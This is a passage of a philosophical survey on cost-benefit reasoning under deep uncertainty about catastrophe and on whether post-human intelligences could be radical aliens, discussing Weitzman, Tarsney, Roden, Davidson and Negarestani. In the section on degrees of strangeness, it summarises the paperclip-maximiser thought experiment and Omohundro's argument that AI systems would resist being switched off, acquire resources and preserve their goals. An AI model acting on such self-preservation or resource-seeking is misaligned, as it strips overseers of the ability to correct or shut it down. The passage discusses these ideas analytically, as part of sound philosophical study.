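Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replied that political institutions already settle conflicts of interest like this, and that every rule for weighing costs against benefits depends on those institutions. Carter and Peterson answered that their puzzle is about how to state the principle, not how to apply it. The puzzle is serious in the salmon case but much less so for human extinction, because the construction company's owners would die too.

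The other puzzle concerns estimates that may be wrong. Suppose scientists put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that their estimate is right. Multiplying the two figures gives one in 100 billion, so the less we trust the estimate, the safer the substance appears. Carter and Peterson rightly call this the wrong conclusion. They also reject using separate limits for the danger and for the reliability of the estimate, because we could then ignore a danger that just passes both limits but not a far less likely one whose estimate is slightly less reliable.

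Part of the answer is that multiplying the two figures leaves out what happens if the estimate is wrong. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg explained in 2010 how to include it. If the estimate is right, the chance of harm is one in a billion. If it is wrong, suppose the chance is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then

(0.01 × 0.000000001) + (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00099,

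or about one in 1,000. Multiplying the first two figures alone would be correct only if the substance had to be harmless whenever the estimate was wrong. For a very unlikely catastrophe, the chance that the scientists have made a mistake may matter more than the figure they calculated. But the sum gives us a number only because we put in one in 1,000, and for many threats nobody knows what to put there.

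### Weitzman and Nordhaus on losses without a limit

Our community knew that it could lose at most 1,000. The American economist Martin Weitzman asked in 2009 what happens to cost-benefit analysis if we can't set such a limit. His answer, which he called the dismal theorem, goes roughly like this:

1. We have only limited data about how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so we are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread.
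2. When we allow for this, the probability of extreme outcomes falls very slowly as they get worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
3. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them, and its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
4. Therefore, the expected value of providing people in the future with one more unit is infinite.

For example, suppose an extra unit of consumption becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. The table compares a thin tail, in which each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, with a fat tail, in which the chance of *n* halvings is 0.1 / *n*². The contribution is the chance multiplied by the value.

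| Halvings | Value of an extra unit | Thin-tail chance | Contribution | Fat-tail chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.011 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1,049 |

With the thin tail, the contributions add up to about 0.67, however many halvings we include. With the fat tail, the contributions keep growing, so their sum has no limit. Taken literally, the theorem implies that we should give up almost everything we have to make sure future people have slightly more.

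Weitzman thought the infinity showed that cost-benefit analysis of climate change depends on assumptions about the very worst outcomes, where we have least evidence. He did not take it literally. William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second assumption unrealistic because it implies that a society would pay any amount to avoid an infinitesimal chance of losing all consumption, and societies do not treat the risk from asteroids that way.

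Nordhaus is right that the theorem does not prove we should make unlimited sacrifices. The expected value is finite if we assume that consumption could never fall below some floor, but it depends heavily on where we set that floor. The fat-tail contributions in the table add up to about 1.5 if we stop after three halvings and about 1,527 if we stop after ten. Someone who sets the floor at an eighth of today's consumption will therefore value protection about a thousand times less than someone who sets it at a thousandth.

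### Tarsney on influence that fades

Looking further ahead may also give us a reason to worry less. If humanity could survive for a billion years, its extinction would be a vastly greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. Longtermists hold that what we ought to do depends mainly on such effects on the very distant future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney tested this view in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by modelling how our influence fades over time.

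Suppose we prevent human extinction this century. Something else might wipe out humanity later, in which case our success would make no further difference. If we failed, another intelligent species might eventually evolve and build a civilisation, which would also reduce the difference between success and failure. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. If they happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that our influence survives for *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

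If events that end our influence occur at a rate *r* of one per 1,000 years, the chance that our influence lasts 1,000 years is about 37 per cent, and the chance that it lasts 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. If civilisation stays the same size and is worth *v* each year, the expected benefit of saving it is *v* / *r*, or 1,000 years' worth, even if civilisation could otherwise have lasted for a billion years.

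Tarsney also considered a civilisation that spreads through space. The volume it can reach grows with the cube of time, so the total benefit is proportional to 1 / *r*⁴. If nullifying events were ten times rarer, the benefit would be 10 times larger for the civilisation that stays the same size, but 10,000 times larger for the one that spreads. The case for focusing on the distant future therefore depends heavily on how often nullifying events happen and whether people will settle other star systems, and we have little evidence about either.

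If we average over our uncertainty about the rate of nullifying events, the lowest rates contribute most to the expected benefit. Suppose we are 99.9 per cent sure that such an event happens once a century, and think there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it happens once every million years. For a civilisation of constant size, the likely rate contributes 0.999 × 100, or about 100 years' worth of benefit, while the unlikely rate contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 years' worth. Most of the expected benefit therefore comes from a possibility we are almost certain is false. Tarsney found that longtermism does well if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views this result depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits.

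### Can tiny probabilities of vast losses dominate every choice?

The problem is clearest in a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. In one version, a stranger threatens to cause a loss of a trillion trillion (10²⁴) unless you hand over 10. You put the probability that the threat is real at one in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸). The expected loss is a million, which is 10,000 times the most our community could expect to lose. If you maximise expected value, you should pay the stranger before you protect the community, and you should pay a second stranger who names a larger number before doing either.

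It may help to lower the probability we assign as the threatened loss gets larger. This is often reasonable, since inventing a large number is easier than causing a large loss, but the probability may not fall as fast as the loss grows. Another objection is that paying the stranger might itself lead to a vast loss. The philosopher Neil Manson used a similar argument against precautionary principles, since any precaution might itself cause the catastrophe. If both possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out, but if the loss is large enough, even the slightest difference in their probabilities will decide the matter.

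Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some limit. But if a thousand independent dangers each have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 1,000. Ignoring each danger would mean ignoring this combined risk, which may be large enough to matter. We could also put a ceiling on how bad any outcome can be, much as Nordhaus rejected unlimited values, but then a billion more deaths would hardly matter in a catastrophe already near the ceiling.

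The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that these difficulties are hard to avoid. Suppose someone is guaranteed a prize and then offered a series of trades, each of which makes the prize ten times larger but cuts the chance of winning it to 99 per cent of what it was. Each trade seems reasonable, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning is about two in a billion. To avoid this result, we must either refuse one of the trades, however large the prize and however small the reduction in the chance of winning, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better than we started with.

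Some dangers are much more plausible than the stranger's. The tournament's estimates of the chance of extinction were far higher, and our community's range starts at one in 1,000. But the chance of a catastrophe is different from the chance that we can prevent it. A donor who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance may believe that her gift lowers that chance by only one part in a billion, so her reasons for giving may still depend on a tiny probability. A government that can lower the chance from 5 per cent to 4 does not have this problem.

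### What more evidence would change

Suppose the community pays for research before it decides. If the research raises the bottom of the probability range from 0.001 to 0.02, the expected loss without protection is at least 20, and the community should pay the 10 under all four rules. If the research instead lowers the top from 0.1 to 0.004, the expected loss is at most 4, and the community should keep its money under every rule except maximin, which takes no account of the change. If the future is graspable, our concern about a catastrophe should respond to what we learn about it. Maximin's failure to do this is a strong reason to reject it as a general rule, or at least to confine it to cases like Gardiner's.

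If the research does not change the range, people who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether to pay for protection. They may differ on which probability to use, how much extra weight bad outcomes deserve, or whether to act when the range gives no single answer. More research might narrow the range enough to make the disagreement irrelevant, but it would not show which rule was correct. Whichever rule it uses, the community has to know that losing 1,000 would be bad and that protection would help prevent it.

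## If it cannot, why does a post-human intelligence become a radical alien?

If our uncertainty about the distant future is radical, we do not even know whether the arrival of a post-human intelligence would be a loss. The argument goes like this:

1. Nothing in our concepts or evidence constrains what the distant future will contain.
2. A post-human intelligence would belong to that future.
3. Therefore, nothing we know constrains its aims, values, experience or form of thought.
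4. An intelligence about which we can say none of these things is a radical alien.
5. To call its arrival a catastrophe or a success, we would have to compare a world that contains it with one that does not, using a standard that applies to both.
6. We cannot make this comparison if we know nothing about one of the two worlds.
7. Therefore, we can say neither that a post-human intelligence would be better than us nor that it would be worse.

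The argument depends mainly on the premise that nothing constrains the distant future. This premise is so strong that it undermines the argument, because "intelligence" is one of our concepts. If nothing constrained the future, we could not say that it might contain an intelligence, so we would have nothing to call an alien. Anyone who wants to use the argument has to limit the premise to minds. They can then accept that post-humans would live in a physical world and need energy, while holding that nothing we know constrains what they would want, feel or think.

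People could defend this narrower premise by pointing out that we have no information about beings nobody has made yet, or by arguing that some minds would not fit our concepts however much information we had. More information would solve only the first problem, just as opening a sealed letter lets us read it if it is in English, but not if it is in a script we wouldn't recognise as writing.

Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, gives a reason to think that we lack information. He finds it plausible that the important features of post-humans will be emergent, meaning that people could not infer them from the starting conditions and would have to let the process run to find out. In the nineteenth century, for instance, mathematicians and philosophers such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege worked on formal languages, and no forecaster could have predicted the computer industry that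 would build on their work. But he adds that once we have observed an emergent feature, we can predict it in similar cases. This kind of ignorance would end when post-humans appeared, so it is closer to unawareness than to radical uncertainty.

Comparing the two worlds may be difficult even if we know a good deal about both. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, software agents run an economy too fast for conscious beings to follow, and they grind up inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. Readers can tell this is dreadful because, as Roden remarks, Stross was free to decide the moral character of his invented world. Roden thinks that with real post-humans, we could not assume that a world without humans would be worse than a world without post-humans. We would still know that losing our planet was bad for us, but under radical uncertainty in the strict sense, we could not predict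 even that loss.

### Four degrees of strangeness

People call an intelligence alien for several reasons, and most of them leave us with plenty to say about it.

| What is strange | Example | What we could still know |
|---|---|---|
| Its aims | An AI that wants only to make paperclips | What it wants, what it needs and what might stop it |
| Its experience | A bat | What it hunts, what it avoids and when it is injured |
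| Its concepts | A mind whose ideas are as far beyond us as number theory is beyond a rat | That it thinks, and some of the effects it has on us |
| Its agency | A being that we would not recognise as doing anything | Physical facts about it, but not that they concern a mind |

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn every material it could reach into paperclips, including the materials in our bodies. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it would then make fewer paperclips. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro similarly uses a chess robot to argue that even systems with very simple goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

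A paperclip maximiser's aim is bizarre, but we understand it, and we infer the danger from it. The AI wants paperclips, paperclips require matter, and we are made of matter. If we did not know whether the machine wanted anything, we could not infer that it would want our atoms. People who fear such a machine are therefore treating the future as graspable, and they cannot also hold that nothing we know constrains the aims of post-human minds. They can argue about how likely anyone is to build the machine and how to prevent it, and their fear should grow or shrink with the answers.

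In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that bats have experiences we cannot access from our human point of view. A review of Roden's *Posthuman Life* (2014) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that a post-human's experience might be inaccessible to us in the same way. This would not prevent us from predicting what a post-human would do. A zoologist who has no idea what it is like to find a moth by its echo can still predict that a bat will eat the moth, because a bat's aims are much less strange than its experience.

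If a post-human's experiences were strange to us, we would find it harder to judge how well its life was going. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that we feel like selves because our sense organs and limbs are joined in one body. A swarm intelligence made of many moving units might have experiences that belong to no self. Roden points out that such a being might be unable to experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse for it. Some of our standards, such as respect for a person's own plans, might then not apply to it, even if we could predict its behaviour very well.

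A mind might also use concepts that we lack. Drawing on Vinge's comparison with the rise of humankind, Roden (2010) says in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* that we might understand such a mind no better than a rat understands justice, number theory or public transport. He has also imagined people whose brains share thoughts directly, in a form much richer than language. If they stopped using language, they might eventually lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express. But this could happen gradually, and Roden suggests that some of them might still be able to talk to us. They could then interpret for the rest of us, whereas no animal can explain human concepts to rats.

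In the last case, unlike those of the paperclip maximiser, the bat and the wordless thinkers, we do not know that we are dealing with a mind. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, considers "agents we could not see, interpret or recognize as agents". We might walk past one as we would a rock. Such a being would be a radical alien in the full sense, and Roden has given the most detailed defence of the idea that one could exist.

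### The disconnection thesis

Roden calls his position speculative posthumanism, the claim that powerful nonhuman agents could arise from some technological process that humans set in motion. People often confuse it with transhumanism, the view that we should use technology to improve human abilities. According to the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), transhumanists mostly want more of what humanists already value, such as reason and self-government, while speculative posthumanists think our successors could be radically different. Roden does not claim that these successors would be better than us, or that we could be compared with them on any scale.

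Roden says that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is, so he does not define a post-human as a descendant that lacks one of humanity's essential features. Such a definition would have made post-humans easier to evaluate. If the ability to deliberate morally were essential to being human, for instance, we would know that some post-humans had lost that ability, and we could ask how bad the loss was.

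Roden relies instead on what he calls the Wide Human, the system of people and the languages, institutions, animals and machines that depend on them and that they depend on. It includes toothbrushes and pet pigs. Under the disconnection thesis, something is post-human if and only if technical changes have enabled it or one of its ancestors to act outside this system. It might be an artificial intelligence, a synthetic organism or a copy of a human mind. It has to be an agent, since otherwise every discarded phone would count. In 2013 he said that existing AI systems did not qualify because they needed humans to build and maintain them and other human inventions to power them.

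Being disconnected does not make something hard to understand. If a colony of robots left the Earth, built its own factories and kept speaking English, the robots would be post-human without being alien. Roden accepts this, and his views about radical aliens have varied. In 2010 he compared the future after Vinge's Singularity to what Immanuel Kant called the thing-in-itself, meaning reality apart from the forms in which we experience it. We can conceive that it exists but cannot describe it. In 2013 he denied that there were any grounds for considering post-humans radical aliens. But Synthetic Zero's *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016) quotes an essay in which he wrote that, among possible post-humans, "we have reason to believe that there might be radical aliens".

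In 2013 he argued that a being no human could ever understand would require a fixed limit on human understanding, and that such a limit would be part of a human essence, which he rejects. He added that technology capable of creating post-humans might also create interfaces between them and us. This gives us some reason to think that people could alter themselves until they understood post-humans. But they might need those alterations, just as people need equipment to breathe underwater even though no human essence forbids it. The argument therefore leaves open whether post-humans would be alien to us as we are now.

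### Bounded and unbounded posthumanism

Many philosophers think there is a limit to how strange an agent can be. Roden calls this view bounded posthumanism. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, sets out the reasoning behind it:

1. Nothing counts as an agent unless it meets certain conditions on how it thinks and acts.
2. Anyone who is aware of being an agent can work out that every other agent must meet these conditions too.
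3. Humans are aware of being agents.
4. Therefore, humans can work out what every agent must be like in these respects.
5. Post-humans would be agents.
6. Therefore, humans can work out that post-humans would meet the same conditions.

How much this tells us about post-humans depends on what the conditions are. In *Posthuman Personhood* (2013), the philosopher Daryl Wennemann holds that agents must be able to justify their actions by reasons and norms they share with a community. If he is right, every post-human will be social and probably use language, even if it is a robot with a very odd body. We could then expect to be able to argue with it.

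Roden defends unbounded posthumanism, which holds that we cannot work out such conditions in advance. We would have to find out what post-humans were like by making some or becoming post-human ourselves. Roden begins with a much less demanding idea of an agent, as a system that maintains itself and can use its surroundings to do so. He replies separately to philosophers who think that only participants in shared reasoning can be agents.

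Rejecting bounded posthumanism removes one reason to expect post-humans to resemble us, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect them to be different. Roden says they might turn out to be social creatures that talk and reason. He also says we would have to settle the question empirically or through technology, so his view is compatible with learning about them from evidence.

### Experiences we have without understanding them

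Some philosophers have studied our own experience to find conditions that apply to all minds. Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought we could discover by careful reflection how experience has to be organised for anyone to perceive a world of objects. One of their main examples is time, which seems to flow continuously into an open future. Many philosophers have thought that no being could experience objects without this flow. If they are right, we already know something about the experience of every post-human that perceives objects.

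Roden replies that much of our experience consists of dark phenomena, which we don't come to understand well just by experiencing them. We can tell two very similar shades of blue apart when they are side by side, but if we see one of them the next day, we may not be able to tell which it is. He thinks that the flow of time is also dark. It seems continuous, but to know whether it is, we would have to examine it at ever finer scales, and our attention and memory are too limited for that. If we can't tell by reflection how our own experience of time works, we have no basis for saying that every mind must experience time as we do.

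This is a good objection to relying on reflection alone, but people can sometimes discover by experiment what they cannot discover by reflection. Psychologists can play two clicks closer and closer together and record when listeners begin to hear only one. They learn something about the experience of time that no listener could have reported unaided. Similarly, a post-human's experience might be dark to the post-human and still leave traces that we could study. Dark phenomena give us reason to doubt that reflection is a source of knowledge about all minds, but they don't show that we have no other source.

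### The hyperplastic agent

Roden's strongest case for radical aliens is an imaginary being that he calls hyperplastic. Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, defines it as an agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its structure without ceasing to be an agent and without losing the ability to make such changes. Suppose the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories. A human might need hours of therapy to break the connection. A hyperplastic agent would find the parts of its brain that store these memories and disconnect them from the taste of milk. (Roden uses "brain" for whatever the agent thinks with.)

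He argues that beliefs and desires would be useless for understanding such an agent:

1. Every mental state depends on a physical state, but there are no laws from which anyone could infer mental states from physical ones.
2. Therefore, a hyperplastic agent that plans a physical change to itself has no law from which to infer what it will believe or want afterwards.
3. Its experience of past changes is no guide either, because its structure may no longer be the one on which it made them.
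4. Therefore, neither it nor any other hyperplastic agent could use talk of beliefs and desires to predict what it will do.
5. Humans interpret strangers by working out what they believe and want.
6. Therefore, humans could not interpret a hyperplastic agent.

If you believe that Lima is the capital of Peru, I can expect you to go on believing it until you find evidence against it. I could not expect this of a hyperplastic agent. It might adjust some part of itself for another purpose and lose the belief, even though the evidence for it had not changed. Roden concludes that such agents would have to describe themselves in completely different terms, and that to understand them we would have to give up the terms we use to understand one another.

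The assumption that nobody can infer mental states from physical ones comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. He held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions to physical ones. In one of Roden's examples, Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that someone has murdered Justin. Some physical law covers what happens in her brain, but it does not mention murder or belief. We attribute the belief to her because it makes sense of everything else she says and does. If she then calls out to ask Justin whether he has finished cutting up the deer, we will decide that she never thought he was dead, even though we have found no mistake in a description of her brain.

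### Does the assumption support the conclusion?

Some philosophers reject Davidson's view and think that psychology could be reduced to physical science. Roden mentions several defences of this position, including John Bickle's argument for a kind of reduction that does not need laws linking each mental state to a physical one. Perhaps every science also has to adjust its descriptions to the case in hand, in which case psychology is not special. Roden does not try to refute these views. He asks what would follow if Davidson is right, or if someone could repair his account. If the reductionists are right, a hyperplastic agent could in principle calculate what each change would do to its beliefs, and the argument fails.

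Even if Davidson is right, prediction does not require strict laws. Doctors have no strict law connecting an anaesthetic with the loss of pain, but they can be confident that a patient will feel nothing. Roden recognises this, so he needs the further claim that a hyperplastic agent's past is no guide to its future. This is the weakest part of the argument, because an agent that can change everything about itself may still leave much of itself unchanged.

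Suppose that each small change has a 1 per cent chance of destroying a particular belief. The belief has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten changes, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Roden would object that the agent could never know the figure was 1 per cent, since each change might make the next one riskier. That objection is fair for an agent that constantly rebuilds itself, but an agent that altered very little would keep most of its old structure, so most of what it had learned about itself would still apply. It could also test a change on a copy of itself.

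A hyperplastic agent would also have good reason to be careful about changing itself. Roden took the idea of such an agent from Omohundro's speculations about intelligent robots, but Omohundro argues that rational systems would tend to preserve their goals. An agent with a goal would be reluctant to make changes that might remove that goal. If it could not tell which changes were safe, it might make none, and we could then interpret it in the ordinary way.

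The milk example raises a further problem. To remove the right connection, the agent must know which parts of its brain store which memories, and that disconnecting them will make milk pleasant again. Knowing this requires inferring mental states from physical ones, which the argument rules out. Roden could drop the example, since it only illustrates what the agent can do. But an agent without such knowledge could not use its abilities to improve its mental life. It could only aim at results it could describe physically.

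Roden accepts that last point. He supposes that a hyperplastic agent has an "Agenda" and avoids changes that would kill it or take away its ability to change. He argues only that it could not express the Agenda in psychological terms. But then we know quite a lot about this agent. It acts to survive, so it needs energy and will probably respond to threats. We might learn to predict it by studying its physical structure, which is how it predicts itself. The argument therefore shows, at most, that one very important set of concepts would fail. A being is a radical alien only if we do not know that any of our concepts of mind, aim or value applies to it, and we know that this agent aims to survive, even if it never describes survival as something it wants.

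In 2018 Roden went further and questioned whether post-humans would have to maintain themselves in any way that we could identify. This removes the last familiar aim, but he accepts that it causes a problem for his own theory. If we cannot recognise an agent, we cannot tell when something has disconnected from the Wide Human. We might already share the planet with post-humans, or never be able to find out whether we do.

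### How much follows if such beings are possible?

Roden calls the hyperplastic agent an ideal limit and says that significant hyperplasticity may not be possible in worlds like ours. He means it to be "salutary not demonstrative", a warning that our ideas about agency may not apply to agents very unlike us. He claims only that some possible post-humans would be radical aliens, not that all of them would be or that any will exist.

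Roden's claim is much weaker than the claim that our uncertainty about post-human minds is radical. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that post-humans would have aims we could identify, and a 10% chance that they would be radical aliens. This person accepts everything Roden says about what is possible, but can still study the likelier kinds of post-human, compare the good and bad things they might do, and take precautions. The other 10% is a catch-all for possibilities that nobody can evaluate. To get from Roden's claim to radical uncertainty, we would also have to show that nobody has any grounds for expecting one kind of post-human rather than another.

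We do seem to have some grounds for reasoning about post-humans. If humans made the first ones, they would probably make them for human purposes and from things they understood, such as computers, brains or language. Post-humans might later change beyond recognition, but we would know something about where they started. That knowledge becomes less useful with each generation that redesigns the next, so the case for radical uncertainty is stronger for remote descendants than for the first minds to disconnect from us.

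Even the claim that radical aliens are possible depends on whether we can count a hyperplastic being as an agent. Roden admits that if agency requires taking part in linguistic or cultural practices, a hyperplastic agent is a contradiction in terms.

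## Is the idea of a wholly alien intelligence coherent?

Roden points out that if only participants in linguistic or cultural practices could be agents, almost no nonhuman animals would be agents. A definition that denies agency to a hunting wolf is a poor way to rule out radical aliens. Davidson, Negarestani and Deutsch offer better arguments, each claiming that we must be able to understand, in some respect, any intelligence we can sensibly talk about. Their critics reply that what we cannot recognise or explain may still exist.

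### Davidson: could we recognise a mind we could not interpret?

Roden borrowed from Davidson the premise that no strict laws connect mental descriptions to physical ones, but Davidson's view of alien minds was nearly the opposite of Roden's. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) attacked the idea that two groups might organise their experience with concepts so different that neither could translate the other. He noticed that people who describe such cases tend to undermine them. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought English could not match the view of the world in Hopi, a Native American language, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

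The quickest version of the argument is about evidence. Suppose a machine flashes its lights in complicated patterns, and after years of work we can't connect any pattern with anything the machine detects or does. This is evidence that we can't interpret the flashes, but it is also evidence that they are not a language. Davidson agreed that a language must be translatable, but he found this short argument unsatisfactory because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language. His fuller argument depends on how we understand speakers:

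1. To say something, a speaker needs many precise beliefs and intentions. Someone who says that a bridge is safe presents herself as believing that it is safe, and intends to do so.
2. We can't attribute such precise beliefs to a speaker without translating her words.
3. We can't translate her words without assuming that she is right about most ordinary things.
4. Therefore, we can identify something as a speaker only if many of its beliefs agree with ours.

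Davidson illustrated the third step with two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a ketch sails past and a friend with good eyesight calls it a yawl, he probably sees the mast correctly but uses the word "yawl" differently. We can work this out because we assume he is right about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat in front of us. If we supposed he was wrong about everything, we could not work out what any of his words meant.

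A sceptic might argue in stages that a wholly alien language is possible. Perhaps English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated them correctly. This is a problem for Roden's suggestion that some post-humans might interpret for others who no longer use language. But we sometimes accept such reports. For example, someone who knows little mathematics might trust a friend who says that a lecture was a proof and not nonsense.

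Davidson's argument also applies to beings that describe themselves only in physical terms, as Roden thinks a hyperplastic agent would. Davidson imagined a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to talk about their bodies instead of their thoughts and feelings. Even if the minister hears only the new words, he can't tell whether people have changed their concepts, since they might use a phrase about nerve fibres to mean what they used to mean by "pain".

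We do sometimes have evidence of a language without being able to interpret it. Nobody can yet read Linear A, a script used on Crete more than 3,400 years ago, but archaeologists are sure it is writing. However, they can understand many of its numerals, and they know that humans wrote it and probably used much of it for accounts. If they knew nothing about the writers and could make out no numbers, they would have a much weaker case for calling it writing.

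If Davidson is right, we could never have good grounds for calling something a speaker unless we could interpret some of what it said. Any post-human we recognised as a speaker would then share many of our ordinary beliefs, though it might know far more and want very different things. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes part of his conclusion, arguing that he equivocates when he moves from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages to the claim that there are no alternative conceptual schemes. If that is correct, a post-human might speak a language we could translate and still have a different conceptual scheme from ours.

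Davidson also assumed that nobody can lose the ability to speak a language and still be able to think. This is doubtful, because an octopus that opens a jar to reach a crab seems to want the crab, although it has no words. But the octopus isn't an example of a radical alien, because we credit it with intelligence by making sense of what it does.

### Nagel: the world may contain more than we can conceive

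In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel defended realism, the view that the world exists independently of our minds, and argued that the world may contain things we could never conceive of. Sedivy writes in *Nagel* (2009) that Nagel champions the intuition that we are contained in the world. Nagel called Davidson and his other opponents idealists because they limited what exists to what we could conceive of.

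Nagel asked readers to imagine that everyone had a permanent mental age of nine. Nobody would be able to understand general relativity, but it would still describe gravity as well as it does now. If one of these people suspected that some truths were beyond all of them, he would be right, even though nobody could confirm it. Nagel then supposed that there were beings whose understanding exceeded ours as ours exceeds a nine-year-old's. They could truthfully say that we cannot conceive of certain things. This would still be true if those beings did not exist and the rest of the world were the same.

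*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* argues that Davidson's view of translation does not commit him to the idealism Nagel attributed to him. A child who knows how to play chess may be able to follow a justification for the claim that a player can force checkmate in two moves. The justification for a claim about checkmate in four moves may be too long for her to follow, but she can still understand the claim because she knows what checkmate is and can count to four. Similarly, we might be able to translate everything a more intelligent being said but not follow its reasons for saying it. Such a being would be strange, but it would not be a radical alien, because we would know what it believed.

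Nagel's argument counts against the claim that if we could never recognise something, it cannot exist, but it gives much less support to the idea of a wholly alien mind. The superior beings in his story have beliefs about us and can tell what we understand, so we already know a good deal about them. If there are facts we cannot conceive of at all, we have no reason to think that any of them concerns an intelligence rather than, say, an unfamiliar kind of matter.

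### Negarestani and Moynihan: what are we saying when we call something intelligent?

In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani looks for the conditions of intelligence by imagining how someone might build a mind in stages. He begins with an automaton called Kanzi that can sense its surroundings but has no concepts. According to *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019), Kanzi might at first register a monkey only as a fuzzy grey item moving near a black one. Then it joins two automata that already speak. They contradict some of its reports, and by revising those reports it learns the difference between how things seem and how they are. It also learns what its words commit it to. For example, if it calls something red, it may also call it coloured, but not green.

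Negarestani concludes that thinking requires standards of correct judgement, which depend on a community with a shared language. A smoke alarm lacks such standards, so it makes no error of judgement when burnt toast sets it off, even though people call this a false alarm.

Negarestani thinks many descriptions of superintelligence depend on the same standards without acknowledging it. They usually include the ability to pursue goals, assess values and improve oneself. In a passage that Le quotes, he argues that each of these abilities presupposes self-knowledge. On his account, a mind acquires self-knowledge by giving reasons and asking for them. He thinks people who keep the abilities but discard these conditions have not explained what they mean by "intelligence". He rejects Roden's unbounded posthumanism, among other views, for this reason.

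Negarestani, in *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, describes two ways of taking a local example as the model for all minds, one of which he calls hard parochialism. Its supporters think general intelligence is just a larger collection of abilities common in nature, such as problem-solving, so putting enough of them together would make a mind. They may believe they have escaped a human-centred view, but they never examine how being human has shaped their idea of intelligence, so they carry human peculiarities into it without noticing.

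Soft parochialism starts with the abilities that let people judge, give reasons and change their minds. On this view, any general intelligence must have these abilities, whatever it is made of. Negarestani thinks this approach is necessary but not sufficient, because our bodies, languages and history affect how we understand even these abilities. He wants researchers to keep separating what every mind needs from what humans happen to have. For example, he asks why an artificial general intelligence would want to make coffee that tastes good to us.

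This raises a doubt that Negarestani and Mackay discuss in a 2018 conversation. If we recognise intelligence only by its similarity to our own reasoning, we may be projecting our own image onto the universe. Negarestani thinks this doubt deserves serious investigation and that research on general intelligence has neglected it.

Moynihan (2019), in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, distinguishes two senses of "possible" to explain the argument. Something may be possible because it could exist or happen, or because the relevant rules allow it. A chess player can physically push a rook diagonally, but that is not a possible move in chess. We could never discover the rules just by counting how often people push rooks diagonally, because players sometimes break the rules.

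Moynihan argues that we can discuss what could exist only if we already understand what follows from what. Someone who says there could be countless kinds of mind must use the word "mind" consistently and tell sound inferences from bad ones. Moynihan therefore calls such talk "parasitic" on our grasp of correct and incorrect judgement. He accepts that there are probably many possible intelligences besides the human one, and claims only that the conditions for talking intelligibly limit what they could be like.

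This argument shows that people who talk about alien minds must follow standards of correct judgement, but not that those minds must follow them too. Needing grammar to describe a volcano does not mean that the volcano has grammar. To show that alien minds must follow these standards, Moynihan needs Negarestani's claim that intelligence consists partly in judging by them. Someone who rejects that claim can say that Kanzi's education explains how a mind like ours might develop, but that other minds might work differently. Deciding that a machine was not really intelligent would also not make it any less destructive if it dismantled the Earth.

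Le thinks the British philosopher Nick Land, whose ideas influenced Negarestani's early work, can answer these objections. One of Land's examples is Bitcoin, whose software separates genuine payments from fraudulent copies without a community that discusses reasons. This is a weak counterexample, because people wrote the rules and care which payments are genuine. Moynihan similarly argues that the purposes of game-playing programs derive from human standards.

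If Negarestani and Moynihan are right, any post-human that deserves to be called intelligent will be able to recognise its mistakes and respond to reasons. Negarestani also claims that reason could correct its ideals, and Le infers from this that we need not fear a malevolent post-human. But a post-human that can reconsider its aims may still keep them, just as people commit fraud even though they can usually follow an argument against it. If it does change its aims, the new ones may be no better for anyone else.

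### Roden: who is doing the interpreting?

Anyone who explains minds by shared practices has to say what makes behaviour a practice. Two people moving pieces of wood on a board might be playing a game or tidying up. Roden thinks the most plausible answer is that behaviour counts as a practice if a competent interpreter would judge it to be one. But he objects that this leaves the interpreter's own ability to judge unexplained. If the interpreter became competent by taking part in another practice, we would need another interpreter to identify that practice, and so on. If it became competent in some other way, there is at least one mind that shared practice does not explain.

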